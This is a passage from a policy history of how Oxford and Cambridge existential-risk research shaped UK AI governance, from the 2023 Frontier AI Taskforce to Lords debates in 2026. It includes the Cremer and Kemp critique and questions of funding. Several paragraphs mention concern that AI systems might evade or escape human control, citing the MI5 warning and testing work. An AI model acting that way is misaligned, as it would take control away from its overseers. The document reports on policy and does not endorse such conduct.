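The Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced AI models, looks most like something the institutes might have designed. In October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) described its first 18 weeks. The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had found one full-time researcher on frontier AI in the department, with three years of experience. By October the team had a combined 150 years of experience. Several companies had promised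 it early access to their models. It had also helped to launch a supercomputer in Bristol and was preparing demonstrations of four kinds of risk, including loss of human control.

Much of this resembles earlier proposals. *Future Proof* had asked for technical experts in government and computing power for safety research. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted the government to measure AI progress itself so that new capabilities would not surprise it. The Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, aimed "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The difficulty over pay was also familiar. Hogarth wrote that the government could not compete on salaries but could compete on its mission.

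Yet the progress report mentions none of the Oxford and Cambridge reports. It does recommend one piece of Oxford research, Jade Leung's doctoral thesis on AI governance, because the Taskforce had just hired her. Leung had co-written both *Future Proof* and *The Windfall Clause*. She joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, and the announcement of her hiring emphasised that job. She later became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI.

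Leung's appointment is weak evidence that any report persuaded the government, since her years at OpenAI would have qualified her anyway. It may still be the most important effect on this list. Officials have many demands on their attention besides reading a report, but an author who joins the government can propose the same things to them in a meeting. Other authors made similar moves. Markus Anderljung, another co-author of *Future Proof*, spent a secondment at the Cabinet Office. Gregory Allen, who helped to write the malicious use report, became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, though he already worked on defence at a Washington think tank and might well have got the job without the report.

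The Taskforce's budget suggests that something besides the reports influenced the government. *Future Proof* had asked for £2.1 million a year to track AI progress and bring in technical experts, whereas the government initially allocated £100 million to the Taskforce.

In autumn 2023 the same department set up a smaller unit, the Central AI Risk Function, which may be closer to what Ord proposed. According to the House of Lords Library, it works with the institute to coordinate efforts to make AI risks less likely and less harmful. Ord had asked for a three-person unit in the business department with much the same job. But any government that took AI risks seriously would want somebody to coordinate the work, so the similarity is only weak evidence that his proposal led to the unit.

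### ChatGPT, the public warnings and the companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In late May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Days later the three executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November the government held its summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute.

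The release of ChatGPT best explains the timing of the government's later action. Ministers had already said in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 that they took the long-term risk seriously, but they gave the work no separate budget. The researchers' arguments hardly changed after that. Once ChatGPT was released, though, ministers, journalists and voters could all try a capable AI system for themselves.

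ChatGPT's release is a poorer explanation of what Britain chose to do, because every government saw it and others responded differently. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy, and the European Union added rules on general-purpose models to a law it was already drafting. Britain hired researchers to test whether models might escape human control. Ministers could as easily have focused on copyright or jobs, so someone must have persuaded them to study this danger.

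The public warnings are one possible influence on Sunak, but they were not independent of the institutes. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and he and Martin Rees signed the May statement. If the warnings did influence Sunak, CSER might deserve a small share of the credit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, probably had more effect when he left Google that spring to speak about the dangers, because newspapers could present him as an inventor who had changed his mind.

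The companies had interests of their own. Voluntary testing by a friendly government is much easier for them to accept than a licensing law, and talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful. But Dario Amodei, who attended Sunak's meeting for Anthropic, and his colleague Jack Clark had both co-written the malicious use report. By 2023 ministers were hearing much the same argument from universities, charities and companies, sometimes from the same people. Nobody outside those meetings can separate the university researchers' influence from that of the others. ChatGPT probably made ministers want to act quickly, and the institutes had probably helped to ensure that people had proposals ready.

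### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Some critics thought the institutes already had too much influence. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that a small and unrepresentative group was defining existential risk on behalf of everyone else.

Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach, a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that it is valuable for people to become, or give way to, enhanced or digital beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Under these beliefs, it can be a catastrophe if humanity survives for a billion years in comfort and equality but never develops advanced technology.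 Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree, and cited a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

The definition affects policy by shaping which precautions look reasonable. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that Ord considered AI the largest existential risk but recommended research on how to build it safely, and that *Future Proof* repeated this advice to the British government. They thought neither gave proper weight to delaying or stopping the technology, or to letting citizens decide. The same field was much more willing to stop dangerous work in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected this was because its leading thinkers hoped for a future that included advanced AI but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

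That is a guess about motives. A more ordinary explanation is that a government can close a few laboratories that work on dangerous viruses much more easily than it can stop an industry spread across several countries. But Cremer and Kemp were right that *Future Proof* did not discuss a halt to AI development as a serious option.

They also wanted researchers to separate the scientific study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. Experts could lead on the science, but the public should have a say in the ethics, for example through surveys and organised deliberation.

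Part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint was about money. They noted that Elon Musk sat on CSER's advisory board and had also given money to FHI, and that Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $14 million. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had made grants of $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2023 Politico reported on links between the movement and Sunak's AI advisers, and reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another organisation, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy had also funded several of the Taskforce's partners, including Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety.

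The danger of shared funding is that advisers' agreement looks like independent confirmation when it isn't. Ministers who heard the same advice from a university, a think tank and a testing company might not have known that one foundation supported all three. Shared funding does not make their advice wrong. In a new field with one very large donor, most qualified people will have taken that donor's money, and a government that refused to work with them would have had few others to ask.

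Cremer wrote that some senior researchers had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared it would offend funders. Several funders replied in the comments on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, an online post about the paper. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for more criticism of the movement. Another commenter wrote that whoever had said funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These were decent replies, but researchers may censor themselves even if no funder would punish them.

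Other commenters disliked the argument itself. One complained that the paper tried to cover too much, often said there was a case against the dominant approach without making it, and ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The last point is a good one, because the institutes had always argued that politics neglects people who are not yet born. But it supports giving future people some representation, and does not show that philosophers at two universities should provide it. The field did publish its critics, since colleagues at CSER reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper in a 2024 anthology.

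The critics also had a reason to make the institutes' influence sound large, since their complaint that the institutes were unrepresentative would matter much less if the institutes had little effect on policy. The critics cited the reference to existential risks in Guterres's plan, Boris Johnson's quotation of Ord, and the advice that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing to the government, but none of these shows that a policy changed.

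### The Lords in 2024 and 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February, three months after the Bletchley summit. According to SCL's legal news item *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". It wanted ministers to pursue the opportunities and deal with near-term risks to security and society. It also saw a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to regulate them.

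The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee looked at how AI would develop over the next three years (Antoniou, 2024). A period that short almost automatically makes distant risks look unimportant, as the risk register's five-year window had. But the committee's complaint that the government was prioritising the risks of advanced AI is some of the best evidence that concern about them had reached policy by then. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications.

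Most of the peers who debated the subject on 8 January 2026 wanted the government to worry more. They started from a speech in which the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future AI systems that might evade human control. He added that AI may never "mean" people harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2012, that a machine need not be hostile to be dangerous. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate traced concern about loss of control back further, to Alan Turing.

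None of the briefing's 44 notes cites an Oxford or Cambridge report from 2014 to 2021. In the full text published by Westminster Brief, twelve peers speak before the minister, and none mentions FHI, CSER or their reports. They cite MI5, the warnings of 2023, Hinton and the heads of AI companies. One quotes Jack Clark, but as a co-founder of Anthropic. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the debate, said that his interest began in his twenties with *The Silicon Idol*, a book by an Oxford astrophysicist published in 1984, two decades before FHI existed.

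Fairfax's requests did not come from the reports either, which had recommended monitoring, research, audits and better planning. He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to seek an international agreement to prohibit it. Cremer and Kemp had accused the institutes of neglecting measures of this kind. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants such a ban, had helped Fairfax prepare his speech.

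The minister who replied was Lord Leong (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). He said that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that the government would spend up to £15 million on research into keeping AI controllable. He did not promise a ban or a date for legislation, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. On 26 January, the Lords heard that the definition of superintelligence, and whether it was achievable, were still debated (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

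Baroness Harding's proposal was the closest to Cremer and Kemp's idea of letting more people decide. She asked whether the government would consider an inquiry for AI similar to the one that the philosopher Mary Warnock led into human fertilisation and embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research, at a time when scientists could manage only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted for 40 years. Harding thought the AI Security Institute was doing good scientific work on what models can do, but that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do. Leong did not address her question in his reply, though he promised to write to peers whose points he had missed.
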